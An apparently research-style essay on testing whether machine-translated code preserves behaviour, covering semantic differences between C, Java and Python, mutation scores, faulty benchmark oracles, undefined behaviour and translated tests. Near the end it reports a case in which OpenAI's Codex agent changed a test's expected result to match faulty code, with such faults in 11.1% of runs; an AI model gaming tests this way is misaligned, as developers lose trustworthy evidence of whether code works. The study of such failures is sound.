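Tests can sometimes prove a formula correct. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so three different inputs are enough to show that two quadratic formulas are the same. This works only if we know that both programs compute a quadratic over the whole range, and a single `if` can make that false. A translation could return n(2n − 1) up to n = 1,000 and something else after that, and no number of tests below 1,000 would show it.

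### Language differences that common inputs hide

Many translation errors come from operations that look the same in two languages and give the same result on ordinary values. Here are five, for C, Java and Python.

| Operation | Ordinary input | Input that exposes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Integer division | 7 and 2: 3 in all three | −7 and 2: −3 in C and Java, −4 in Python |
| Remainder | 7 and 3: 1 in all three | −7 and 3: −1 in C and Java, 2 in Python |
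| Rounding to a whole number | 3.5: 4 in all three | 2.5: 3 in C and Java, 2 in Python |
| Adding 1 to a 32-bit integer | 5: 6 in all three | 2,147,483,647: −2,147,483,648 in Java, 2,147,483,648 in Python, undefined in C |
| Length of a string | "cafe": 4 in all three | "café": 4 in Java and Python, 5 in C if the text is in UTF-8 |

Rabbi and colleagues list mistakes in computing remainders of negative numbers and in rounding halves among the real errors in GPT-4o's translations. A program with this kind of error finishes without reporting a problem but gives a wrong result.

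In Python, C and Java, the quotient q and remainder r of a divided by b satisfy a = bq + r. Python's quotient differs from that of C and Java in cases like `compute_average`, so its remainder differs too. This affects very common code, such as the test `x % 2 == 1` for an odd number, which is true for −3 in Python but false in Java, where the remainder is −1. When `i` is 0, `(i - 1) % n` gives the last position of a circular list in Python, but in C it gives −1, which is outside the array.

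These differences appear only when the two operands have opposite signs and the division is not exact. Many contest problems allow only positive numbers, and tests that follow this rule cannot reveal the differences. The translation is still wrong by the definition of equivalence, because the source program has a defined result for −7. The error is harmless if nobody runs the program on a negative number, but a company that moves a function into a larger system may not be able to rule out negative inputs.

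How often tests expose the rounding error depends on where the numbers come from. Python's `round` rounds a half to the nearest even number, while C's rounds it away from zero. (Rabbi and colleagues group Java with C, which is right for positive halves, but Java's `Math.round` turns −2.5 into −2 where C gives −3.) Random decimals almost never end in exactly .5, so they would almost never expose the error. The average of two whole numbers ends in .5 half the time, and in half of those cases the whole part is even, which is when Python and C disagree on positive numbers. The chance p that a random input exposes the same mistake is therefore nearly zero in one program and about 25% in another.

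Overflow and text encoding can hide behind short, plain strings. This Java function computes a checksum of a string:

```java
static int checksum(String s) {
    int h = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < s.length(); i++)
        h = 31 * h + s.charAt(i);
    return h;
}
```

A natural Python translation is:

```python
def checksum(s):
    h = 0
    for c in s:
        h = 31 * h + ord(c)
    return h
```

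For "hello", both functions return 99,162,322. For "banana", the Python version returns 2,898,612,069, which is too large for a 32-bit Java integer, so the Java version wraps around and returns −1,396,355,227. For words in lower-case English letters, the two functions agree only when the word has five letters or fewer, so twenty tests on words that short would all pass.

An extra line in the Python version can imitate the wrap-around, but the two versions would still give different results for the emoji 😀. Java stores it as two 16-bit units and Python treats it as one character, so the result is 1,772,899 in Java and 128,512 in Python.

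TransCoder's inputs are badly suited to finding either error in other functions. Its strings contain no accented letters or emoji, so they cannot expose a difference in encoding. The numbers in its integer arrays never exceed 100, so their sum would overflow only in an array of more than 21 million elements. Products and powers overflow sooner, but with such small values, overflow is still unlikely in much ordinary code.

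### Lines executed and bugs caught

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Low coverage is a definite gap, because a test cannot reveal an error in a line that it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence. Take this function for the price of sending a parcel, where the weight is a whole number:

```python
def postage(weight):
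    if weight > 20:
        return 15
    return 5
```

Two tests, with parcel weights of 10 and 30, give 100% line coverage. A translation that changes `>` to `>=` passes both tests but charges 15 instead of 5 for a parcel that weighs exactly 20.

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite detects such errors. A tool inserts one small bug into the program, runs the tests, records whether any test fails, and repeats this with other bugs. The mutation score is the share of inserted bugs that the suite detects.

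| Planted bug | Weights at which the result changes | Detected by 10 and 30? |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | All except 20 | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 20 | No |
| 20 becomes 21 | 21 | No |
| 15 becomes 16 | Above 20 | Yes |
| 5 becomes 6 | 20 and below | Yes |

The two tests detect three of the five bugs, a mutation score of 60%. Adding tests for 20 and 21 raises the score to 100% without changing line coverage. Some code changes don't affect the program's behavior, such as writing `>= 21` instead of `> 20` when weights are whole numbers. No test can detect these changes, so they should not lower the score, but identifying them requires deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in every case.

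The gap between coverage and mutation score matters more now that language models write tests. A developer at the software consultancy Scott Logic, who used AI to move about 10,000 lines of Java to Rust, found that models easily produce test suites with nearly 100% coverage, and recommends mutation testing to check whether those suites would catch a small bug. Mutation scores also help compare a test suite with its translation, and *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports large drops in the score after translation on some projects.

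Even thousands of tests can have a low mutation score, which is the share of deliberately planted bugs that they catch. Hassnain tested the study's own inputs by taking translations that behaved like the original C and planting bugs in them, each a different operator or a constant changed by one. For the command-line tools `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `uniq`, 8,574 test cases caught only 20% of 1,892 planted bugs. Excluding those that provably changed nothing, 935 bugs went uncaught, and 619 of them were in code that the tests never executed. The other 316 were in code that the tests did execute, so better coverage alone would not necessarily have caught them. For a small library, the tests caught 91% of 64 planted bugs.

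The usefulness of a mutation score depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real translation errors. Swapped operators are more like a programmer's slips than a misunderstanding of how Python rounds. For one system, Hassnain therefore also planted a bug more typical of translation, an integer calculation done in 32-bit floating point, which loses digits in large numbers.

Entin and colleagues compared test suites with similar coverage, which they generated for COBOL programs in two ways. They used language models for some tests and symbolic execution for others. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead the program down each possible path. The models' tests covered about 88% of lines and the symbolic ones 85%. Branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes the tests try, was about 52% for the models' tests and 47% for the symbolic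 ones.

The symbolic tests were nevertheless more useful. Entin and colleagues had four models correct their translations using either the symbolic tests or the models' own tests, then ran the corrected translations on the 500 new inputs per program. Translations corrected with the symbolic tests passed between 59% and 66% of the new tests on average, depending on the model, compared with between 49% and 55% for those corrected with the models' own tests.

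Entin and colleagues explain the difference with a line of C that reads text into an eight-byte buffer without checking its length. The input "hello" runs the line without error, but an input that is too long writes past the end of the buffer. Symbolic execution tends to produce awkward inputs like this, while models tend to produce ordinary ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment somewhat favours the symbolic tests, because many of the 500 new inputs contain control characters, odd spacing or truncated text, which symbolic execution is good at finding. The advantage might be smaller on well-formed business data.

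### Coverage in real projects

Benchmark programs are short, so a few inputs may execute most of their lines, but tests of real software can miss whole functions. *ALPHATRANS* (Ibrahimzada, Ke and colleagues, 2024) translated ten open-source Java projects into Python and measured method coverage, the share of methods that at least one test calls. The measure is lenient because a method counts as covered even if the test runs only one of its branches.

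The developers' own tests covered 56.57% of the 4,654 methods. Coverage ranged from 94.14% for Commons CLI to 13.02% for Commons FileUpload, a library that handles files sent to a website. For the untested 43.43% of methods, the system could check only that the translation was valid Python. The risk is probably lower than this figure suggests. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found that many of the untested methods were abstract, with no code to mistranslate, or simple methods that only read or set a value.

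They also report a strong correlation, 0.92, between a project's method coverage and the share of its methods whose translations passed the original tests. Much of this is true by definition, because methods that no test covers can't count as passing. Among covered methods, the correlation across the ten projects drops to about 0.36, which is too weak to mean much with so few projects. FileUpload has the lowest coverage, but 68% of its covered methods passed, the second-highest share of the ten. Higher coverage let the researchers check more translations, but there is little sign that well-covered projects were translated better.

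Generated tests can reach some of the code that developers' tests miss. Ibrahimzada and colleagues gave EvoSuite, a program that writes Java tests automatically, two minutes per class. Its tests alone reached a method coverage of 66.87%, compared with 56.57% for the developers' tests. Coverage rose from 13.02% to 70.31% on FileUpload but fell on three of the ten projects, including Commons CSV, where it went from 90.64% to 74.04%. Combining the two suites would cover at least as much as the better one on every project.

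Some of the generated tests also had no assertions (statements that compare a result with its expected value), and others checked only trivial properties. A test without assertions can detect a crash but not a wrong answer. EvoSuite's ten extra points of coverage are therefore worth less than ten extra points from the developers' tests would be. A mutation score for each suite would measure the difference.

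### Do more tests explain more failures?

Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model, between more tests and more failures. They take this as evidence that a more rigorous test suite is better at checking whether a translation preserves behaviour. Extra tests do make it harder for a translation to succeed, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so the correlation does not show how large this effect is.

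Across the five datasets, GPT-4's failure rate has a correlation of about 0.66 with the number of tests. Two of the datasets are the real projects, Click and Commons CLI, with about 41 and 14 tests per file. None of the translations of these projects reached the tests, so the number of tests cannot have caused their high failure rates. Most failures on the other datasets may also have little to do with the tests, because compilation errors, the most common kind across the seven models, happen before any test runs.

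The evidence from the three remaining datasets is mixed. CodeNet has one test per program and EvalPlus has 16, yet GPT-4's success rates in translating from Python were almost identical, at 79.9% and 79.3%. On AVATAR, which has 25 tests per problem, GPT-4's overall rate was much lower. But it succeeded on 70.8% of AVATAR's Java programs and 52.2% of its Python programs with the same tests, so that difference of almost 19 points came from other factors.

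A fair experiment would keep the translations fixed and vary only the number of tests. *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing* (2025) does this for tHinter, a tool it presents that uses test results to find the lines where a translation went wrong. The researchers ran tHinter with 10,000 tests, then with random selections of 200 and 50, and its accuracy dropped significantly with 50. Harder programs can't explain the drop, but the experiment measured how well the tool locates errors, not how well tests detect them. A similar experiment on AVATAR could measure the effect on success rates. Running stored translations on one, five and all 25 of their tests would show how many wrong translations pass the smaller sets.

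## Where the expected outputs come from, and what happens when they are wrong

More tests catch more errors only if each expected output matches what the source program produces. In existing benchmarks the expected outputs often don't match, and how they go wrong depends on the oracle that supplied them.

### Three oracles and one bug

This C function decides whether a year is a leap year:

```c
int is_leap(int year) {
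    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099 but the wrong one for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Here are two Python versions:

```python
def is_leap_a(year):
    return int(year % 4 == 0)

def is_leap_b(year):
    return int(year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0))
```

`is_leap_a` is a faithful translation of the C function, including its bug. `is_leap_b` follows the calendar, so its result differs from the C function's for 1900. Only one version passes a test with the input 1900, and which one depends on the oracle.

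Many benchmarks supply recorded outputs. In CodeNet and AVATAR, these are what a correct solution to a contest problem should print, so they depend on the problem and not on the program being translated. Someone who recorded the outputs for `is_leap` from a calendar would write 0 for 1900, so the faithful translation would fail and the corrected one would pass.

A reference solution is a program for the same task, written in the target language, and its outputs serve as the expected outputs. Lachaux and colleagues test TransCoder this way, and *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method. The expected output for 1900 then depends on whether the person who wrote the Python reference made the same mistake as the person who wrote the C program.

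The source program can also supply the expected outputs, in which case the expected output for 1900 is 1. UniTrans, Yang and colleagues' translation system, does this for the tests it generates. A language model generates ten inputs, and UniTrans runs the source program on them and keeps the valid inputs with their outputs. *BabelCoder* (Rabbi, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also runs the source program to get the expected outputs for its generated tests.

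Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, used C programs to produce the expected outputs for translations into Rust. They took 104 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and wrote a script for each that generates random inputs, usually 100, within the problem's limits. They ran the C solution on these inputs and stored what it printed. About 30% of the problems had no C solution, so a researcher wrote one for each and submitted it to LeetCode's judge. The judge's verdict shows whether the C program solves the problem, which is irrelevant to whether the Rust program matches the C program.

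| Oracle | Possible mistake | Faithful translation | Unfaithful translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | The source program gives a different output | Fails | Passes if it gives the recorded outputs |
| Reference solution | The reference behaves differently from the source program | Fails if a test input exposes the difference | Passes if it behaves like the reference |
| Source program | The source program has a bug | Passes | Fails if it lacks the bug and a test input exposes it |

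One wrong expected output is enough to reject every faithful translation, since a translation has to pass all the tests. An unfaithful translation can pass only if it reproduces the wrong output. Few programs will happen to compute a number that somebody mistyped in a file of recorded outputs. A mistake in a reference solution is more likely to be reproduced, because models tend to make the same mistakes as people.

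The C++ function `compute_average` drops the fraction. If the Python reference contained `(a + b) / 2`, which keeps it, a translation with the same wrong formula would pass on every input, while a correct translation would fail whenever the sum is odd. With ten random inputs, a correct translation would pass only if all ten sums were even, which happens about one time in 1,000.

### Wrong references in the TransCoder data

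Many references in the TransCoder test data contained this mistake. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a study of whether models translate better after explaining the program, found faults in more than 25% of the items for C++ to Python translation. The validation and test sets together had about 567 items.

| Fault | Items affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference | More than 100 |
| Test requires exact equality of numbers that programs may round differently | More than 40 |
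| Test compares placeholder values, such as the largest integer | About 12 |
| Test input makes no sense for the function | 7 |
| Wrong or non-standard C++ source program | About 5 |

More than 60 of the Python references used `/` where the C++ program divides integers. Others had a wrong range, wrong indentation, an undefined variable or no return statement. Lachaux and colleagues checked their test scripts by putting a second copy of the reference in the translation's place. This check could not reveal a wrong formula, because a wrong reference and its copy give the same output.

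Yang and colleagues cleaned the dataset in all three languages after noticing that it caused many of GPT-3.5's failures. Of its 948 functions, 568 had tests in at least one language (464 in Python, 482 in Java and 467 in C++). Four programmers corrected these 568 functions by hand, and two people cross-checked each correction. They found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 58 in Java and 62 in C++. If no function had more than one error per language, the errors affected 23% of the 568 functions in Python, 10% in Java and 11% in C++.

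These 252 errors include wrong expected outputs, functions whose logic differs between languages, functions that crash or do not compile, and faulty tests. The paper gives the number of each kind only in its replication package. The counts from *Explain-then-Translate* give a rough breakdown for one translation direction. If its categories do not overlap, wrong references account for about 60% of the faults and faulty tests for most of the rest.

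Integer division probably explains much of the excess in Python. C++ and Java share the same rule for `/`, so a programmer can safely copy the operator between them, but not into Python.

A reference can also differ from the source program without containing a bug. *ExeCoder* (2025) describes functions that return an integer in one language and a Boolean in another. Both versions solve the task, but Java does not allow comparing an `int` with a `boolean`, so the test cannot run on a translation whose return type differs from the reference's. The paper presents a corrected test set, TransCoder-test-X.

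Correcting the faults raised scores considerably. *Explain-then-Translate* tests GPT-3.5 in six configurations, which differ in how much of the function's signature the prompt contains and whether the model first explains the program. On the original data, five of the six scored within 1.5 points of each other. After the corrections, every configuration scored 7.0 to 10.4 points higher, and a different one ranked first. The faults therefore affected scores more than most of the choices under study did.

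Some of this gain may be new false passes. For numerical results, the corrected tests accept a difference of up to about 0.1% and compare absolute values, so they would accept 5 where the reference gives −5. This looser rule applies to only some functions and is unlikely to explain most of the gain, given how many references were wrong.

Wrong references also limit the score a faithful translator can reach. With 100 wrong references among 567 items, a system that translated every program faithfully could score at most about 82%, assuming that at least one test exposes each wrong reference. On the original data, GPT-3.5 scored 80.8% when it translated directly and 92.5% with Self-Debug, a method in which a model revises its translation after seeing test results. *Explain-then-Translate* attributes the improvement to this feedback, and argues that wrong tests lead a model to "over-correct"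 its code until it no longer matches the source program. This is an inference, since the paper has no score for Self-Debug on the corrected data, but it is plausible because 92.5% is about ten points above the limit for faithful translation.

There is also direct evidence that models make the same mistakes as the references. Yang and colleagues inspected 52 of GPT-3.5's failed C++ to Python translations on the cleaned data and attributed 29% to numerical precision. Their example is a translation that uses `/` for integer division. On the original data, such a translation would have passed if the reference had the same mistake.

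Cleaning should therefore lower the score of a system that often makes this mistake. TransCoder's results are only weak evidence that it does. Its score from C++ to Python fell from 44.5% in its original evaluation to 36.6% in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But its score from Java to C++ fell from 80.9% to 27.8%, far more than 62 corrected C++ functions could explain, so something else about the set-up must have differed.

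### Programs that fail their own tests

When the expected outputs are recorded, running the source program on its own tests is a simple way to check for problems. If it fails, the fault could lie in the program, the expected output or the harness.

Rabbi and colleagues did this for AVATAR while evaluating BabelCoder. They kept 240 of the 250 Java programs and 239 of the 250 Python programs, so 21 of 500 (4.2%) failed their own tests. Kowalczuk and colleagues removed a larger share, 10.8%, but that included programs that did not compile or that crashed, and the two harnesses may have used different compilers and time limits. Both percentages count removed programs, so they don't measure how many tests were wrong.

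In a later study of false failures, Rabbi and colleagues found and removed four AVATAR cases whose tests contained logical errors. Four is a small number for a dataset of this size, but the researchers came across these cases while examining failures and did not audit every test.

If the source program's output on a valid input differs from the recorded one, the test rejects faithful translations and passes only wrong ones. Removing such programs before translation, as both groups did, is the right remedy if the aim is to measure faithfulness.

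Reference solutions can fail in the same way under better tests. HumanEval-X is a collection of short problems with solutions in several languages, and EvalPlus has more tests for the Python versions of those problems. Rabbi and colleagues used the EvalPlus tests to rescore 35 translations by another system, and had to exclude four because the reference solutions failed. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a reference solution may have passed its original tests only because they were weak.

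AdaTrans uses two oracles that sometimes disagree. While repairing a translation, it compares the Rust program's outputs with recorded outputs for two or three examples per problem, but its final check uses the C program's outputs. Hassnain examined the 100 problems for which the released translation builds and found seven where the C program does not reproduce the recorded outputs, so a faithful translation of those programs cannot pass the examples.

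Hassnain compared the 100 Rust translations with the C programs and found defects in nine. In three of the nine, the Rust follows the recorded outputs instead of the C. The final check worked fairly well here, since AdaTrans counted only one of the nine as solved. If the recorded examples had been the only check, a translation could have passed by departing from the program it was supposed to match.

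This finding may also change how to read a result in the AdaTrans paper, where nine translations in one complete run passed the examples but failed the final check. Liu and colleagues conclude that the code fitted the few examples too closely, and they suggest using more. That explanation is reasonable for most such failures, but more examples would not help where the recorded outputs differ from the C program's.

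### Should a translation keep the bugs?

By the definition of equivalence, `is_leap_a` is the correct translation and `is_leap_b` is wrong. Many programmers would find this odd, since only `is_leap_b` handles 1900 properly.

Hassnain applies the definition strictly. *His2Trans* (2026), a system for translating whole C projects into Rust, translated a small text-buffer library. One function in the translation gives the correct result where the C gives a wrong one, and Hassnain counts this as a defect. In 12 of the study's 160 defects, the Rust follows either a bug fix or a recorded output. Someone who prefers the intended behaviour might drop these 12, which would still leave more than 90% of the defects.

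The main argument for keeping bugs is that people and other programs come to depend on them. Microsoft's Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet, did, and Excel had to be compatible with its files. Correcting the mistake would shift the dates in a huge number of existing spreadsheets by a day. Dependence can also be hidden. If a payroll program subtracts one day to compensate for a faulty date function, fixing the function makes the payroll wrong.

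A second reason to preserve bugs is that it makes test results easier to interpret. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how the company used AI agents to replace 86 Go services, about 500,000 lines of code, with a single TypeScript service. The rule was to rewrite the system "bug-for-bug" and leave improvements until later. The same tests ran against both systems, so any difference in the results was an error. If the translation also improves the program, a difference could be either an error or an improvement, and a person has to check each one. Some translation systems tell the model in the prompt not to fix bugs in the original code.

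Mindstone is describing its own project, so its account is not independent evidence that the two systems behave identically. The old services had no tests, so AI agents had to write roughly 7,500. But the argument about differences holds whether or not the migration went well.

But software is meant to do a job, and someone who pays for a new version may not want the old mistakes in it. Contest benchmarks are implicitly based on this view, because their recorded outputs define the right answer to a problem. Translating C to Rust also has a purpose beyond copying behaviour, because Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors that C allows.

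Liu and colleagues give an example of how matching the original program's behaviour can conflict with producing safe Rust. C2Rust, a translator that follows fixed rules, matched the C program on 100 of the 104 problems, while AdaTrans averaged 81%. But every file that C2Rust produced contained unsafe blocks, where the programmer may bypass some of the compiler's memory checks. These blocks made up 98% of its code, while AdaTrans used them in about 1% of its files. C2Rust is better at matching behaviour, but its output lacks much of the protection that people want from Rust.

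This is a good reason to measure safety separately, but a weaker one for letting a model decide which behaviour to change, because old programs often have no written specification and the model has to guess what the programmer intended.

A hash function in one of the *His2Trans* test projects shows how such a guess can go wrong. The C function reads a string up to the first zero byte, which marks the end of a string in C. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated it into a Rust function that reads every byte it receives. Claude Code also wrote a test requiring the bytes `ab` and the longer sequence `ab`, zero, `cd` to have different hashes, but the C function gives both the same hash. The new behaviour is sensible in Rust, where strings may contain zero bytes, but a faithful translation would have failed this test if it had been among the provided ones. *His2Trans* also notes that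 the project's tests could not call the C function directly, so they did not reveal the difference.

It is better to require a translation to keep the source program's bugs, because each valid input then has one expected output, which anyone can get by running the source program. Users who want a bug fixed can fix it before or after the translation, as a separate change with its own tests. *Explain-then-Translate*, for example, corrected about five of the C++ programs in the TransCoder data. If the corrected program then supplies the expected outputs, a faithful translation also does what its users want.

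### When the source program has no right answer

The rule to copy the source program only works if that program has a defined behaviour. This C function does not have one for every input:

```c
int grows(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

For the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows, which is undefined behaviour in C. The C standard allows a compiler to produce code that does the addition and wraps around to a negative number, so the function returns 0. It also allows a compiler to assume that the addition never overflows and replace the whole comparison with 1.

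If someone compiles `grows` and records its output as the expected value, that value might be 0 with one compiler and 1 with another compiler or optimisation setting. A Python translation, `int(x + 1 > x)`, returns 1 because Python's integers do not overflow, so whether it passes depends on how someone compiled the C program. The test should not count, because its input is invalid.

The same applies to many memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. A Rust version may stop with an error message at that point and still be a correct translation. Even someone who insists on keeping every bug can accept this, which removes part of the conflict between faithful translation and memory safety.

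It is hard to tell which inputs trigger undefined behaviour. Hassnain counts a difference between the C and the Rust only if the input passes three checks. First, the C program must run without a sanitizer report when compiled with GCC and with Clang. Sanitizers are tools that detect invalid memory accesses and other undefined operations while a program runs. Second, the program must give the same result at three optimisation levels. Third, it must give the same result whether the type `char` is signed or unsigned, a choice that C leaves to the compiler. The byte 233, for example, becomes −23 as a signed `char`. One difference in a text-decoding library depended on this choice, so Hassnain did not count it.

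The sanitizers did not detect that one C program read old data left over in memory, so Hassnain had to exclude the program by hand. Other operations are defined but have no single right result. For example, the C standard does not specify which numbers `rand()` returns, so when a translated neural-network library replaced that function and produced a different sequence, Hassnain did not count the difference as a defect.

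A strict reading of the C standard can also excuse a serious failure. One Rust translation of `uniq`, a command-line tool that removes repeated neighbouring lines, crashes. But the C version adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which is undefined in the 2017 edition of the C standard, although C++ allows it. Under this reading, the C program has no defined behaviour on any input it reads, and a crash is as acceptable as the right output. Hassnain therefore leaves the crash out of the count, but a user who has run the C version for years without trouble would surely see it as a failure.

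The alternative is to use one compiled version of the program as the oracle, so that every input on which it runs reproducibly has an expected output. That would count the `uniq` crash as an error, but it would also require translations to reproduce the incidental behaviour of one compiler. Hassnain compromises by treating choices that GCC and Clang document for 64-bit Linux, such as the size of the type `long`, as part of the source program, but not undefined behaviour.

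Of 180 candidate defects, Hassnain excluded only 12 because the C had undefined behaviour or the input broke a condition stated in the original code or its documentation. A harness that used the C program's recorded outputs as the expected outputs would have marked the translations wrong in these 12 cases too, if its tests had included the same inputs.

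## When the tests themselves must be translated

A unit test, which checks a single function or class, is itself a program in the source language. Even with good inputs and the right expected outputs, it cannot simply run on the translation. Here is a Java method that splits a line of text at its commas, with a test for JUnit, Java's usual testing framework:

```java
static List<String> fields(String line) {
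    return Arrays.asList(line.split(","));
}

@Test
void testFields() {
    assertEquals(List.of("a", "b"), fields("a,b"));
    assertEquals(List.of("a", "b"), fields("a,b,,"));
}
```

The second assertion holds because Java's `split` drops empty strings at the end. Python's `split` keeps them, so this obvious translation is wrong:

```python
def fields(line):
    return line.split(",")
```

For `"a,b,,"` it returns `["a", "b", "", ""]`. The second assertion would expose the error, but the Java test cannot call a Python function and compares Java lists, not Python ones. There are three ways to handle this: test the whole program through the text it reads and prints, build a bridge between the two languages, or rewrite the test in Python.

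### Testing the program from outside

Contest benchmarks don't need translated tests because their programs only read and print text, which is the same in every language. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to real software, using 21 open-source projects that work through the command line or web requests and 11,616 tests adapted from the projects' own suites. The same tests run on the source program and the translation, and the source program must pass all of them before a project enters the benchmark.

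These tests find many errors that a compiler misses. When Claude Code translated the projects with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, all 21 translations built but passed only 48.2% of their tests on average.

Much software can't be tested from the outside in this way. Li and colleagues left out libraries, which other code calls directly, and programs with graphical interfaces. They also removed tests of internal debugging features and other details specific to one implementation. An outside test can check `fields` only if some command's output depends on it. If the program always strips trailing commas before calling `fields`, the program still behaves correctly despite the error, and no outside test will fail. The error would appear only when new code calls the function.

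### Calling the translation from the original tests

A bridge lets the original tests call the translated code. Qi and colleagues use JPype and pybind11, which connect Python to Java and C++, to run translated functions from Python unit tests. This is fairly easy for numbers and short strings. Objects such as lists are harder, because the bridge has to present a Java list in a form Python can use and carry any changes back.

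AlphaTrans, the Java-to-Python system by Ibrahimzada and colleagues, tests each translated method in isolation using GraalVM, which can run both languages together. It replaces one Java method with its Python translation, leaves the rest of the program in Java and runs the Java tests. The Java tests execute about 27 methods each, so in a fully translated program one broken method can make a test fail even if the other 26 are correct. In GraalVM, 24.50% of the 4,654 methods passed the Java tests, while only 2.88% passed every translated test that reached them. However, GraalVM could not run another 15.84%, more than a quarter of the methods that the tests covered.

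Testing across the bridge also gives some wrong results. In *MockingBird* (Ke, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2025), three people judged the translations of 700 methods from three of the same projects. Of the 301 translations that passed under GraalVM, 17 were incorrect, and another 53 failed even though they were correct. One of those 53 failed because the Python code removed an item from a list in a way that works on a Python list, but the bridge had given it a Java list, and Java threw an exception.

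The false passes that Ke and colleagues describe come instead from gaps in the original tests. For example, one Java method returns an option's long name if the short name is missing. The Python version also does this if the short name is an empty string, but none of the developers' tests used one. A bridge leaves such gaps in place and adds false failures.

*Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) tests the bridge separately by converting Go values to Rust and back, then checking that they have not changed. The values come from existing unit tests, so other values may still be converted incorrectly. The check also misses any mistake that the return conversion undoes, such as swapping two fields on the way to Rust and swapping them again on the way back.

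Engineering effort is another obstacle, because each pair of languages needs its own bridge. *MatchFixAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three recent translation and checking tools range from 3,843 to 19,052 lines of code. Such tools typically support only one pair of languages.

MockingBird avoids the bridge by logging each method's arguments, result and changes to objects while the Java tests run. It then rebuilds these values in Python and checks that the translated method, given the same arguments, produces the same result and changes. Ke and colleagues found no false passes and six false failures among the 700 methods. One false failure involved a hash function, which need not return the same number in Python as in Java.

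A recording can also reveal more than the original test, because it includes everything a method returned and not just what the test's author chose to check. In an example from *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026), one test of a Go library that parses people's names checks only that the parser does not crash on "I am a Popsicle". The Rust translation passed this test, but a check of the parsed values found that the full name was wrong.

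MockingBird tests each translated method alone, replacing the other methods it calls with stand-ins that replay recorded results. A pass therefore does not show that the translated methods work together.

### How an assertion changes in translation

A translated test can run on the finished program without a bridge, and whoever maintains the new program will need tests in the new language anyway. But the test may be mistranslated too. The table shows what can happen to the second assertion about `fields`. The wrong function is the Python version above, and the correct one removes trailing empty strings.

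| Change | Python assertion | Wrong function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `assert fields("a,b,,") == ["a", "b"]` | Fails | Passes |
| Dropped | (none) | False pass | Passes |
| Weakened | `assert len(fields("a,b,,")) >= 2` | False pass | Passes |
| Wrong expected value | `assert fields("a,b,,") == ["a", "b", ""]` | Fails | False failure |
| Wrong value that the wrong function returns | `assert fields("a,b,,") == ["a", "b", "", ""]` | False pass | False failure |

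Dropping or weakening an assertion can only cause false passes. A wrong expected value can cause both false failures and false passes, as a wrong recorded output can. The last row is what you would get by running the faithful test on the wrong function, seeing it fail and "correcting" the expected value to match the function's output, so such a case need not be a coincidence.

Coding agents sometimes change a test's expected result to match faulty code. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* describes a run in which OpenAI's agent Codex was writing new tests for a Python library. Codex first wrote a test that required a particular error message when inputs were missing, and the library's code contained a check meant to produce it. The code instead failed later with an unrelated error about subtracting empty values, so Codex changed the test to require that error. The study found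 faults in how the agent chose or kept expected results in 75 of 675 test-writing runs (11.1%), but the rate may be different for translating tests.

Fixed rules are safer where the values are simple. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) uses 18 small converters, one per target language, to translate Python assertions about numbers, strings, lists and similar values. Even these converters need care. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, while JavaScript's only checks whether they are the same object, so the JavaScript tests call a library function instead. A number that may be absent is written as plain `5` in Python but `Some(5)` in Rust.

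Some tests have no counterpart in the target language. Five of the 164 problems in one benchmark use types such as `Any`, which C++ and Rust cannot express, so Cassano and colleagues omit them for those languages. *CRUXEval-X* (2024) extends their translation rules, replaces some types with more general ones, and discards the small portion of the data it still cannot convert. Omitting a problem at least doesn't cause wrong verdicts on the others.

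### Tests that language models translate

Language models can translate tests that are too complicated for fixed rules, but they make mistakes that rules would not. Rabbi and colleagues had models convert the EvalPlus tests from Python to Java, and found errors in about 5–10% of the 164 cases under standard prompting. Most came from mismatched types, and in several cases the model invented a wrong assertion, so correct Java translations failed. When the researchers specified the Java types in the prompt, the error rate fell below 1% for all three models.

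The 5–10% figure may be an underestimate. Rabbi and colleagues looked for the causes of failures, so they would not have noticed a conversion error that made a test too lenient.

The results for ReCodeAgent, a system of several cooperating agents, look much better. Ibrahimzada and colleagues report that it translated all 1,484 tests from 18 projects (Go to Rust, Java to Python and Python to JavaScript), and that only 11 of the translated tests had a different number of assertions from the original. The researchers also compared the expected values in 1,891 equality assertions, and all matched.

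Matching counts make it unlikely that the agent dropped many assertions, and matching expected values rule out one kind of wrong assertion. Neither comparison looks at the input. Both assertions about `fields` expect `["a", "b"]`, so a translated test could contain this line twice:

```python
assert fields("a,b") == ["a", "b"]
```

A translated test can have the right number and type of assertions, with the right expected values, and still let the wrong function pass. It can also build the wrong object before the assertion or call the wrong method without changing the assertion counts.

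In the paper's own manual check, two people started from an analysis by two language models, examined 174 of the translated tests, and judged 88% to be accurate. That leaves about 21 faulty tests in the sample alone, more than the 11 mismatched counts in the whole set. The 12% error rate may not hold for all 1,484 tests, because the sample included every Python-to-JavaScript test but only 100 of the 1,410 others. The rate also doesn't show how many of the faults would change whether a translation passes.

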